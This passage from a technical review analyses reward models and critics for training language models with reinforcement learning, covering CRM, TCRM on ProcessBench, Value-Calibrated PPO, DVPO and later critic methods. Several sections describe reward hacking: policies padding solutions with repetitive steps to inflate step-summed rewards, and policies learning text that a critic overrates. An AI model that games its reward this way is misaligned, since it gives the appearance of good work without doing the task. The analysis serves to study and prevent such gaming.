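Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the connection between steps and outcome into the model itself. In their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), a solution enters a "wrong state" at the first step after which it can no longer reach the right answer. The network predicts h(t), the probability that this happens at step t, given that it has not happened earlier. The probability of having avoided a wrong state through step t is

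S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the three steps of a solution have h values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, S falls from 0.9 to 0.72 to 0.36. The final S is the predicted probability that the answer is right.

For a correct solution, training minimises −log S(T), where T is the last step. For an incorrect one whose first wrong state is at step z, it minimises

−log(1 − S(T)) − log[h(z) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(z − 1))]

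The extra term teaches the model where the solution went wrong. In the example, if the solution went wrong at the third step, the bracket equals 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

Before the end of a solution, S(t) reflects whether anything has gone wrong so far. The paper describes it as the probability of eventual success, which is a different quantity. Suppose a solution needs three steps and the policy has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal error at each. The chance of success is 73 per cent at the start and 81 per cent after a sound first step, but S is 1 at both points if the model classifies that step as sound.

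S can also never rise, whereas a coherent probability must sometimes rise to balance its falls. If S falls at step 2 and step 4 then proves step 2 right, S stays low. CRM therefore has a consistent probabilistic meaning but does not satisfy the coherence condition.

The method also depends on knowing where the first fatal error occurred. Its training data, from the Math-Shepherd collection, include step labels that researchers obtained by sampling continuations and checking their answers. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested how much these labels matter by training CRM with fewer of them and using it to pick one of 128 candidate solutions to each MATH-500 problem. CRM picked a correct solution 56.6 per cent of the time with all the labels, 47.6 per cent with a tenth of them and 38.2 per cent with none. A standard outcome reward model, which is simpler, scored 49.2 per cent, much better than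 CRM without the labels.

With the labels, CRM's advantage in choosing finished solutions is small. On MATH-500 with 128 candidates, it leads the strongest other reward model by 0.8 points with a Qwen base and 2.2 points with a Llama base. When choosing among 64 answers outside mathematics, it has the highest accuracy in four of five subjects, including biology and history.

The gains are larger in beam search, which compares unfinished solutions. With 100 samples per problem, CRM reached 63.0 per cent on MATH-500 using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative. Using the 7-billion-parameter version, it reached 64.1 per cent, compared with 61.1. With Llama it was slightly behind, at 41.0 per cent compared with 41.3. On problems from China's university entrance exam, it led with all three base models, by 1.7 to 4.6 points.

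For policy training, the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to log S(T). The table shows simple averages of the published accuracies on six benchmarks. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Source of the reward | Without an answer check | With an answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9 | not reported |
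| PQM, which ranks steps by their value | 36.6 | not reported |
| PURE, which uses the lowest future step score | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

CRM alone did better than a reward based on the true answers, but the benchmarks are small. On AIME 2024, CRM scored 43.3 per cent alone and 33.3 per cent with the answer check added, a difference of three problems.

During training with the ordinary process reward model and with PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The policies had learned to write long, repetitive solutions. The policy trained with CRM did not, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues attribute to the link between CRM's rewards and the outcome. A simpler reason may be that log(1 − h(t)) is never positive, so a policy cannot increase its total reward by adding steps. If a reward model gives each harmless sentence a positive score, a policy can increase its total by repeating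 such sentences.

They derive these rewards from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. The usual guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not cover training without an answer check, because the potential is not zero at the end of a solution and it supplies the entire reward. The policy therefore maximises the model's estimate of correctness. The experiment is evidence that this estimate was hard to exploit, at least over the length of training they tried.

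### When a falling score marks a mistake

A model that predicts success from each prefix can also detect errors, because a mistake usually makes success less likely. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test. Each of its 3,400 cases is a mathematics problem with a step-by-step solution from one of 12 language models. The task is to find the first incorrect step or conclude that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions, and the benchmark includes only those on which three of at most five experts agreed.

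Nikulkov illustrates the approach with a simple problem in which x + y = 3 and x is 1 greater than y. The incorrect solution correctly derives 2y + 1 = 3, then writes "2y = 2, so y = 2" and ends with x = 3. TCRM's score is steady over the first two steps and drops sharply at the third. At the token level, the drop occurs exactly where the error first appears.

This works because a policy that has written y = 2 will probably reach a wrong answer. But the size of the drop depends on what the policy is likely to do next. The probabilities below are invented.

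| Step | Chance of success before | After | Difference | Ratio | Is the step wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "y = 2", by a policy that never checks | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.05 | yes |
| "y = 2", by a policy that usually checks | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.89 | yes |
| A valid but awkward method | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.63 | no |
| An error in a problem the policy rarely solves | 0.03 | 0.003 | −0.027 | 0.10 | yes |

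A policy that checks its answers by substituting them into the equations would detect this mistake, because 3 + 2 is not 3, so the mistake barely lowers its chance of success. A rule that flags any drop of more than 0.2 would miss this mistake and wrongly flag the awkward method. It would also miss the error in the hard problem, where the chance of success was already low. A rule based on the ratio would catch the error in the hard problem, but would still miss the mistake that the policy usually corrects.

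Nikulkov tried three such rules: the change in the raw score, the change after applying σ, and the ratio of the two σ values. For the plots of the x + y = 3 example, the paper loosely interprets σ of the score as the probability that all steps so far are correct. This value is also not exactly the probability of success, because σ of an average score differs from the average of σ over the possible final scores.

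A solution can also contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a mistake is 3.5 per cent for the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8 per cent for MATH, 32.2 per cent for OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH. These solutions account for 521 of the 2,221 in the benchmark that contain a mistake. A perfect predictor of outcomes would give all 521 a high final score, so only a temporary drop in the score could reveal their mistakes.

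### TCRM on ProcessBench

ProcessBench reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. The first, a, is the share of incorrect solutions for which a model finds the exact first mistake, and the second, b, is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is F1 = 2ab / (a + b). A model that finds the first mistake in 30 per cent of incorrect solutions and accepts 90 per cent of correct ones scores 45, while a model that accepts every solution scores 0.

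Nikulkov trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with TCRM on the same math data as ImplicitPRM, using labels only for final answers. The last column below gives the average recalculated without GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, mathematical data | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 | 36.9 |
| TCRM, general preferences | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
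| ImplicitPRM | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| ImplicitPRM without a reference model | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on step labels | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 75.3 |

TCRM and ImplicitPRM are about equally good at this task. TCRM has the highest average of the models trained only on outcomes, 1.7 points above ImplicitPRM. But GSM8K counts for a quarter of that average, and it is not a fair test because Nikulkov chose each model's classification rule and threshold to maximise F1 on it. On the other three parts of the benchmark, the version of ImplicitPRM that drops the reference model's probabilities is slightly ahead of TCRM.

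The choice of training data makes a much larger difference. TCRM trained on general preferences averages 23.7, even though the same kind of model was good at predicting which of two responses people would prefer. Training on mathematical outcomes instead almost doubles the average without any step labels. This puts TCRM ahead of four older process reward models that were trained on step labels, which average from 26.6 to 42.1.

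The best model trained on step labels is still 33 points ahead. It is nine times larger, but size is not the main reason, because the 7-billion-parameter model in the same series averages 73.5. Step labels contain information that final answers lack, especially about mistakes that do not change the answer.

### ProcessBench in late 2026

Researchers still use the benchmark, and strong language models that are not reward models do well on it. *GPRM* (2026), from November, lists averages of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, two older OpenAI models that read a solution and judge its steps. *LeanPRM* (2026), from October, reports a ProcessBench score of 79.5 for an 8-billion-parameter language model before any training on the paper's step labels. If that score is comparable to Nikulkov's averages, a model of TCRM's size can now match Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

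Step labels are still valuable for models that output a score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) flags the first step at which the estimated probability of a valid solution falls below one half. Its method improved on an ordinary supervised model by 9.2 per cent, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had far more step-level training data, performed best overall. A model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

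*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gets the information about steps from a language model's own ability to evaluate reasoning instead of from people. The resulting model, trained without any step labels, beat a language model used directly as a judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes recognising right answers from detecting wrong steps and recommends reporting both. By the same reasoning, TCRM's 44.9 does not measure how well it predicts success.

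The gap between the two properties depends on what counts as a mistake. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas *LeanPRM* applies a stricter standard to proofs. A model trained on final answers would probably do worse under the stricter standard, because a solution can reach the right answer without justifying every step.

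## Experiment: policy training with the reward model as critic

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model's weights. Both networks score text for quality, but the critic has to score unfinished responses from the first update onwards, and ordinary preference training barely constrains the reward model's scores for those.

### How an incoherent critic shortens responses

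Yuan and colleagues found that initializing the critic from a reward model can ruin training on problems that need long chains of reasoning. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so it did not directly favor shorter responses. But the advantages were higher for earlier tokens.

The researchers trace this pattern to the copied critic. The reward model gave lower scores to shorter prefixes, which look like incomplete answers, so the critic's predictions rose as a response got longer. In PPO, each rise counts as evidence that the latest token was better than average.

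A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose no token makes any real difference, so every true advantage is zero, and the critic's score rises by m at every token, including the last step to the final reward. Every temporal-difference error then equals m. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, so with T − t tokens left the estimate is

Â_t = m(1 + λ + … + λ^(T−t−1)) = m(1 − λ^(T−t)) / (1 − λ)

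At λ = 0.95, the last token gets m, a token with 14 steps left gets about 10m, and tokens far from the end get 20m. Because the formula levels off, a steady rise in the scores would separate only the last few dozen tokens from the rest. For a trend to span a long response, the scores would have to rise faster near the beginning.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and therefore writes less. This explanation is incomplete, because a bonus shared by every possible next token favours none of them on average. The error can shorten responses only if it differs between stopping and continuing, as it does with a low-scoring critic.

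Suppose the expected final reward is 0 however long the response is, and the critic's score rises steadily from −1 to 0 over 1,000 tokens, or by 0.001 per token. After 100 tokens the score is −0.9. If the policy stops there, the end token has an estimated advantage of 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9. If the policy instead continues to 1,000 tokens, the estimate for the next token at λ = 0.95 is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. Training therefore strongly reinforces any early stop. At λ = 1, both choices have an estimated advantage of 0.9, so the preference for stopping disappears.

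### Training the critic before the policy

In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues introduced Value-Calibrated PPO, which changes PPO in two ways. Before policy training, they train the critic to predict the final rewards of responses sampled from the frozen policy. During policy training, they use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a smaller λ for the policy's advantages.

The first change trains the critic to predict the expected final reward under the starting policy, which a coherent reward model should already do. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the scores reaching the right range, and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens matter. The slow phase improved the policy's results. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6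 per cent when the critic had first been trained for 50 steps and 30.1 per cent when it had been trained for 100. With 150 steps it was 25.1 per cent, possibly because the critic had begun to overfit.

The paper's headline result is a rise from 5.6 to 49.0 per cent on AIME, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. However, the first figure comes from a run with 8,000 tokens of context and the second from a run with 16,000. With 8,000 tokens for both, the score rises from 5.6 to 41.9 per cent. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic, reached 35.8 per cent with 8,000 tokens and 38.9 per cent with 16,000. On science questions and programming problems, the new method and GRPO scored within a point of each other.

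| Method, 8,000 tokens of context | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| Value-Calibrated PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| Value-Calibrated PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Value-Calibrated PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| Value-Calibrated PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

These runs show that the policy benefits from a λ below 1 once the critic is good. They are weaker evidence about the effect of each of the two changes separately. Yuan and colleagues report that performance dropped notably when the critic was not trained in advance, but give no figures for that run. Their run without separate values of λ has the same AIME and science scores as the λ = 1 row, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, no run tests a smaller λ for the critic's targets.

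*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, fills the larger gap. It combines both changes with five others, including one that makes λ depend on the length of the response. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. When the changes were removed one at a time, removing the critic's advance training lowered the score the most, to 11, and the responses collapsed as before. Removing the separate values of λ lowered it to 33, and removing any one of the other five changes lowered it to between 45 and 55.

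For a response of l tokens, *VAPO* sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05l). That gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the advantage estimate's horizon is always roughly a twentieth of the response. In either case, the final reward has a direct weight of about two billionths at the first token. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions.

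This makes one of the theoretical claims in Value-Calibrated PPO important. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can go into the advantage estimate without adding bias to the policy's updates. Their derivation rewrites the estimate as

a weighted average of returns over 1, 2, 3, … steps − V(s_t)

and then drops V(s_t), correctly, because it doesn't depend on the token that the policy chose at step t. But with no reward before the end, the return over h steps is simply the critic's prediction V(s_{t+h}), and this does depend on the chosen token. At λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens from the end, such predictions have more than 99 per cent of the weight. If they are wrong, the average update can be wrong too, as with the early stops above. The claim is true only at λ = 1. The good results at smaller values show that the retrained critic was accurate enough for this task, and ordinary PPO's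 5.6 per cent shows what happened when it was not.

### A coherent reward model as the critic

A coherent reward model could make the advance training unnecessary. Nikulkov tested this by using a reward model trained with TCRM, the two coherence penalties, in three ways:

- as the starting point for a separate critic, which then trains as usual
- as a frozen network, with an adapter trained on top of it to serve as the critic
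- as a frozen network that serves as both reward model and critic.

The adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the network's original weights unchanged. All the networks started from Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from the data for Olmo 3, an open language model, and responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long. Nikulkov applied the penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a separate loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The critic therefore had to predict only the reward model's final score, which is what TCRM trains it to do.

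| | Ordinary PPO | LoRA critic | Frozen critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak GPU memory (GB) | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Time per training step (s) | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |
| Time to update the critic (s) | 12.4 | 13.0 | 0 |

The frozen critic reduces memory by 27 per cent and step time by 19 per cent compared with ordinary PPO. Nearly all the time saved comes from not updating the critic. The LoRA critic saves as much memory, but its steps are 2 per cent slower than ordinary PPO's, which Nikulkov attributes to an inefficient implementation.

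During training, Nikulkov rated the policies' responses with a separate reward model and found similar scores for all the set-ups. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the final policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. It chose the TCRM policy's response in 33.7 per cent of cases and the ordinary policy's in 34.3 per cent. It called a tie in 9.2 per cent, and its choice changed with the order in 22.8 per cent.

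The difference is −0.6 percentage points. For two shares a and b of the same n prompts, its standard error is

√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n) = √(0.68 / 1,000) = 0.026

or 2.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about −5.7 to +4.5 points. Nikulkov calls the two policies statistically equivalent, but the test only failed to find a difference, and a deficit of 5 points would be compatible with the data. The interval also leaves out the variation between training runs, since it compares just two final policies.

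The TCRM policy that was judged used the LoRA critic, but the headline time savings come from the frozen critic. The quality of the policy trained with the frozen critic was assessed only through the separate reward model's scores, which were comparable to those for ordinary PPO. This policy also moved 26 per cent less from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Nikulkov suggests that a frozen critic avoids the noise of imperfect critic updates. But the ordinary PPO run also used a different reward model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the critic from that of the reward.

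### What a test at λ = 1 can show

Nikulkov set λ to 1 for all these runs, so the advantage of each token is the final score minus the critic's prediction for the prefix before it, R − V(s_t). The prediction serves only as a baseline, and a baseline that depends only on the prefix does not change the average update. Even a critic that always outputs 0 would therefore push the policy in the right direction on average, though with more noise.

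Nikulkov's other measurements indicate how much coherence might reduce noise in the advantages. At λ = 1, the advantage is the gap between a prefix's score and the final score. On the Skywork test responses, the square of this gap was on average 11 times as large for the ordinary Llama reward model as for TCRM. If both models' final scores have a similar spread, a frozen copy of the ordinary model would thus give much noisier advantages. Large batches reduce such noise, though, and Nikulkov's contained 1,024 responses. A run with a frozen ordinary reward model as the critic would show how much of the benefit depends on coherence.

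Nikulkov also reports that TCRM was accurate as a critic from the first step, while a critic that started from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps to give the ordinary critic time to learn led to a worse policy. This is a fair argument against warming up the critic during the run, because the frozen steps used up prompts without improving the policy. It does not contradict the success of Value-Calibrated PPO, which trains the critic before the main run and can reuse it in later runs.

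The experiments do not show whether TCRM's scores are accurate enough for bootstrapping, where the advantage depends on the difference between two predictions. There is reason to doubt this at small values of λ. The ratio of TCRM's step-by-step change to its gap from the final score suggests that most of the change over a single token is noise, and at λ = 0 the advantage consists entirely of that change.

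### Replacing the reward model with a frozen value model

Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), the method in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, goes further and removes the reward model from policy training. It trains a "global value model" on scored responses, freezes it, and uses its output to update the policy.

The model estimates Q(τ, s, a), the expected final reward after the policy adds token a to prefix s. The input τ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, which should indicate how good the policy is. The researchers train the model with temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the response's score. The scores come from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. When the researchers instead gave preferred responses +1 and rejected ones −1, the model ranked test responses slightly better.

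Policy training then follows PPO, but uses Q as each token's advantage. In text, Q(s, a) is the value of the prefix that includes the new token, so DVPO reinforces each token according to how promising the response looks after it. In the example about whether 91 is prime, the ordinary advantages for the two steps of the sampled response "No, it is 3 × 31" are +1.2 and −3, while DVPO would use 3 and 0. The average update is the same in principle, because the two kinds of advantage differ by V(s), which doesn't depend on the token. But an advantage of 0 doesn't directly lower the probability of the wrong multiplication, which falls only because better steps are reinforced more. The paper's theory subtracts a baseline, which would make that advantage negative again, but its description of the method does not.

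DVPO is a more demanding test of prefix scores than Nikulkov's, because its policy training uses no final reward that could correct the value model's errors. Language-model judges compared the resulting policies with reference models on two benchmarks, and the table shows the win rates.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard: PPO | GRPO | DVPO | AlpacaEval 2: PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
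| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 42.6 |

DVPO has the highest score in every row. Its lead over PPO with Llama 3 8B is only 0.1 and 0.2 points, so the consistent ranking is more convincing than any single difference. The largest gains came with models already trained to follow instructions.

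DVPO used 23 per cent less memory and 32 per cent less time per step than PPO with the 8-billion-parameter model, and 34 and 43 per cent less with the smaller one. Compared with GRPO, which also has no critic to train, DVPO used only 6 and 2 per cent less memory. It was still faster, by 17 and 41 per cent, partly because GRPO needs several responses to each prompt. DVPO also needed fewer steps than PPO. With the larger model, its reward peaked after about 800 steps, compared with 1,250.

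The researchers present further evidence that the frozen model judges responses better than PPO's critic. The frozen model's token values, averaged over a response, ranked the better of two UltraFeedback responses higher 68.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for the critic at the end of PPO training. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the figures were 63.3 and 57.5 per cent. This comparison gives the frozen model an advantage, because it learned from responses by many models, while a critic learns to predict rewards for one policy's own responses, not to rank other models' finished answers.

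The token values in the paper's illustration may be inaccurate. Two responses to "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" begin with "Beijing is". One continues "not an island" and the other "an island located". The researchers highlight the high value of 0.21 at "not". But the value after "Beijing is" is −0.26 in one response and −0.62 in the other, although the same prefix should have the same value under a given policy. Different policy samples τ for the two responses could explain the discrepancy, but then the choice of sample would affect the values almost as much as the words do.

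### What the equivalence lemma assumes

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* also gives a theoretical argument for freezing the value model. Policy training collects no new human judgements, so a critic that learns from a fixed reward model cannot gain information that was not in the preference data. The researchers conclude that training a value model directly is just as informative.

Their lemma compares two estimates of the action values Q^π. One comes from a reward model and the other from direct training. The lemma assumes that each is within ε of the true values for the current policy:

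|Q₁ − Q^π| ≤ ε and |Q₂ − Q^π| ≤ ε

The estimates are therefore within 2ε of each other, so they lead to nearly the same policy updates when ε is small. This is correct, but it would be true of any two accurate estimates, however they were obtained. The lemma assumes accuracy, which is the difficult part, and gives no reason to expect that a model trained in advance will be accurate or stay accurate as the policy changes.

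The earlier example of prefixes A and B shows how the assumption can fail. Their values under the original policy are 2 and 1.2, so a frozen value model scores A higher. If the policy learns to choose the best ending after either prefix, the true values become 3 and 6, but the frozen model still scores A higher. Its error for B grows from 0 to 4.8.

The information argument has the same flaw. New responses from the policy contain no new evidence about what people prefer, but they show how the policy now tends to finish its responses, and a value depends on both. The researchers' argument that rewards do not depend on which policy produced an answer is reasonable for finished answers but not for partial ones.

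Conditioning on τ is meant to solve this problem, since a frozen model could in principle take new samples from the changed policy as input. The paper does not isolate how much τ helps, and it calls the model "policy-agnostic" in the analysis but policy-conditioned in the method section. The researchers acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail if the policy changes a lot, and they suggest refreshing the value model periodically. Nikulkov's frozen critic has the same weakness, and it has no input that describes the policy. At λ = 1, however, an outdated baseline only adds noise.

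### Describing the policy to the critic

Several papers from 2026 give the critic explicit information about the current policy. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that DVPO's samples describe a policy weakly, because different policies can write similar text. Their model instead predicts the policy's chance of solving a new prompt from a record of 256 earlier prompts and whether the policy solved each one. When the policy improves, the updated record changes the prediction, so the model doesn't need retraining.

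The researchers tested this on checkpoints of three language models during GRPO training on mathematics, using prompts that were new to V0. They measured how often V0 gave a higher score to a prompt that the policy usually solved than to one it usually failed. V0 did so 69 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 56 per cent for an ordinary value model that the researchers kept retraining. V0 also identified which of two checkpoints did better on the same prompt in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. Knowing which checkpoint was stronger overall would be enough to get many of these cases right, so the first result is better evidence that V0 can distinguish between prompts.

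V0 (the value at state zero) scores only the prompt. It can replace GRPO's group-average baseline or help decide how many responses to sample for each prompt, but it cannot show which token in a response was a mistake. Zhang, Yao and colleagues leave token-level values to future work.

### Critics that reason before they score

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, question whether a network can calculate good values in a single pass. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten runs per size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the results varied widely between runs. The researchers connect this to a result from complexity theory that some value functions require long sequential calculations, which a network with a fixed number of layers is thought unable to do in one pass. That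 result does not show that the values of ordinary mathematics solutions are among these functions, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

Their alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. Its prompt states the policy's size and its recent average reward. The critic first imitates reasoning by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

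1 − (r − v)²

where r is 1 if the solution turned out correct and 0 if not, and v is the critic's score divided by 10. The average reward is highest when v is as close as possible to the true chance of success, so the critic has the same target as a coherent reward model. It then continues to learn alongside the policy.

Training improved the critic's estimates more than the description of the policy did. GPT-5 itself, given the same prompt, estimated the policy's chance of success with an average squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic. Removing the information about the policy raised the trained critic's error to 0.058. General skill at mathematics is evidently not enough to predict how often a particular model will succeed.

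The generative critic was also better than an ordinary one at comparing possible next steps. Given eight candidates, it picked the one with the highest true value 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary critic and 12.5 per cent for guessing. Its squared error was 20 per cent lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training, and about 50 per cent lower on two unfamiliar sets, AIME 2024 and a set of difficult science questions. This should help when the policy starts to write solutions unlike those the critic first learned from.

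The effect on the policy was smaller. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the generative critic, 50.4 per cent with Value-Calibrated PPO and 50.2 per cent with GRPO. Nearly nine-tenths of the lead over Value-Calibrated PPO comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems, although Shan and colleagues also found a clear lead in repeated runs. Each training iteration with the generative critic needed about 2.1 times as much computation as one with ordinary PPO. Value-Calibrated PPO led GRPO by only 0.2 points here, whereas Yuan and colleagues reported a lead of 6 to 10 points on AIME, so the benefit of a well-trained critic seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

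Shan and colleagues argue that a critic is safer than a process reward model because its values act as a baseline and leave the policy's objective unchanged. This is true at λ = 1, and it makes a critic safer there than an added reward such as the one in TDRM. At smaller values of λ, the policy can still learn to write text that the critic overrates, until the critic's training corrects the mistake.

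### Learning values from other attempts

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic other attempts at the same problem, along with their rewards. These attempts show what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to succeed or fail. The policy never receives them, so it can be used as usual after training.

The critic's input must not include the end of the response it is scoring. Otherwise, the critic could predict the final reward perfectly, every advantage R − V would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Any extra information must therefore be independent of the next token, given the prefix, as separate attempts at the same problem are. In a test, a critic given the response itself and its reward reached zero training loss, but its token values were uncorrelated with those of the proper in-context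 critic.

To measure accuracy, Manvi and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each of nine points in 16 solutions. In the middle third of the solutions, the error was 0.12 for the in-context critic and 0.29 for an ordinary one. The in-context critic's loss fell by about 10 per cent each time the number of attempts doubled.

The researchers then ran the comparison missing from Nikulkov's experiments. They used PPO to train a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They tested each critic with λ close to 1 and with λ = 0, where the critic's errors enter the update directly.

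| Method | λ | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | – | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO, in-context critic | 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| PPO, in-context critic | 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

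With λ = 0.99, the better, in-context critic made little difference. With λ = 0, the ordinary critic left the policy about where it started, while the in-context critic gave the best result on every benchmark. Two critics can therefore look equally good at a high λ even though only one is accurate enough for bootstrapping. Nikulkov's result at λ = 1 doesn't show which kind of critic it used.

The researchers say the results are similar at λ = 0.99 because the estimate then relies mainly on the final reward. This is doubtful for long responses, because a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of only 0.00004. For most tokens in such a response, the estimate is a weighted sum of the critic's changes over roughly the next 100 tokens. It is unclear why this removes the in-context critic's advantage.

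The method also uses more data than the policy's training set contains. The policy trained on one response to each of 1,024 problems, but the critic also took other attempts at each problem as input. The critic's training data contained 32 attempts per problem, each up to 32,000 tokens long, so it needs a very long context.

The experiment also does not test a policy that keeps changing. Manvi and colleagues trained the critic once, calculated its values for the 1,024 responses and stored them throughout policy training. In a longer run, developers could give the critic new attempts from the updated policy, which might keep its values current without retraining, but the researchers have not tried this. Researchers could run the same comparison on TCRM at λ = 0 without new data, since its scores for every prefix are already available during training.

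## Experiment: using prefix scores as rewards for individual steps

A critic's predictions affect policy training only through comparisons, but some methods use each step's score directly as a reward. Suppose a reward model scores the three steps of a solution 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where each score is the chance of reaching the right answer. The total reward is 2.1. Adding two steps that merely restate the result leaves the chance at 0.9 but raises the total to 3.9, so the policy learns to pad its solutions.

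A value already includes the reward still to come, so adding up the values at each step counts the same reward once per step. More accurate values do not solve this. Under an exact value function, the next score equals the current one on average, so a policy with a 40 per cent chance of success receives about 0.4 for every step it writes, whether or not the step is useful.

Rewarding each step with the change in score avoids the problem. If the prompt scores 0.4, the three steps get rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5, and the two empty steps get zero. If the scores are exact values, each change is the step's advantage, which averages zero over the policy's possible next steps. The policy therefore can't increase its expected reward by writing more steps of its usual kind, only by choosing better ones.

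### Replacing the final reward or adding to it

Developers can replace the final reward R with the differences between consecutive prefix scores, as long as the last difference uses R in place of the predicted final score. This is potential-based shaping, so bad scores add only noise, provided that training credits each step with the sum of all the differences from that step on.

Keeping the final reward and adding the differences with a weight α has another effect. If the reward model gives the finished response a score f, the total is

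R + α(f − V(prompt))

When f equals R, this is the original reward multiplied by 1 + α, minus a constant for the prompt. But R often comes from a program that checks the answer, while f comes from a learned model. With α = 1 and a prompt constant of 0.4, a wrong answer that the model scores 0.9 would earn 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which would reward the policy for producing such answers. Setting the potential to zero at the end would remove the 0.9.

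Another option is to credit each step with only its own difference, without adding the later ones. This is the same as setting λ to 0 in generalized advantage estimation, so it exposes the policy to the full error in the scores.

### Training on summed step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented the padding problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO and a program that checked the answers, then tested whether adding a learned reward model helped.

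The process reward model learned from automatic labels. A larger model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step was labelled correct if any completion reached the right answer. A prefix with a 20 per cent chance of success per completion gets this label 83 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. The scores therefore resemble the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and most steps that don't ruin the solution score close to 1.

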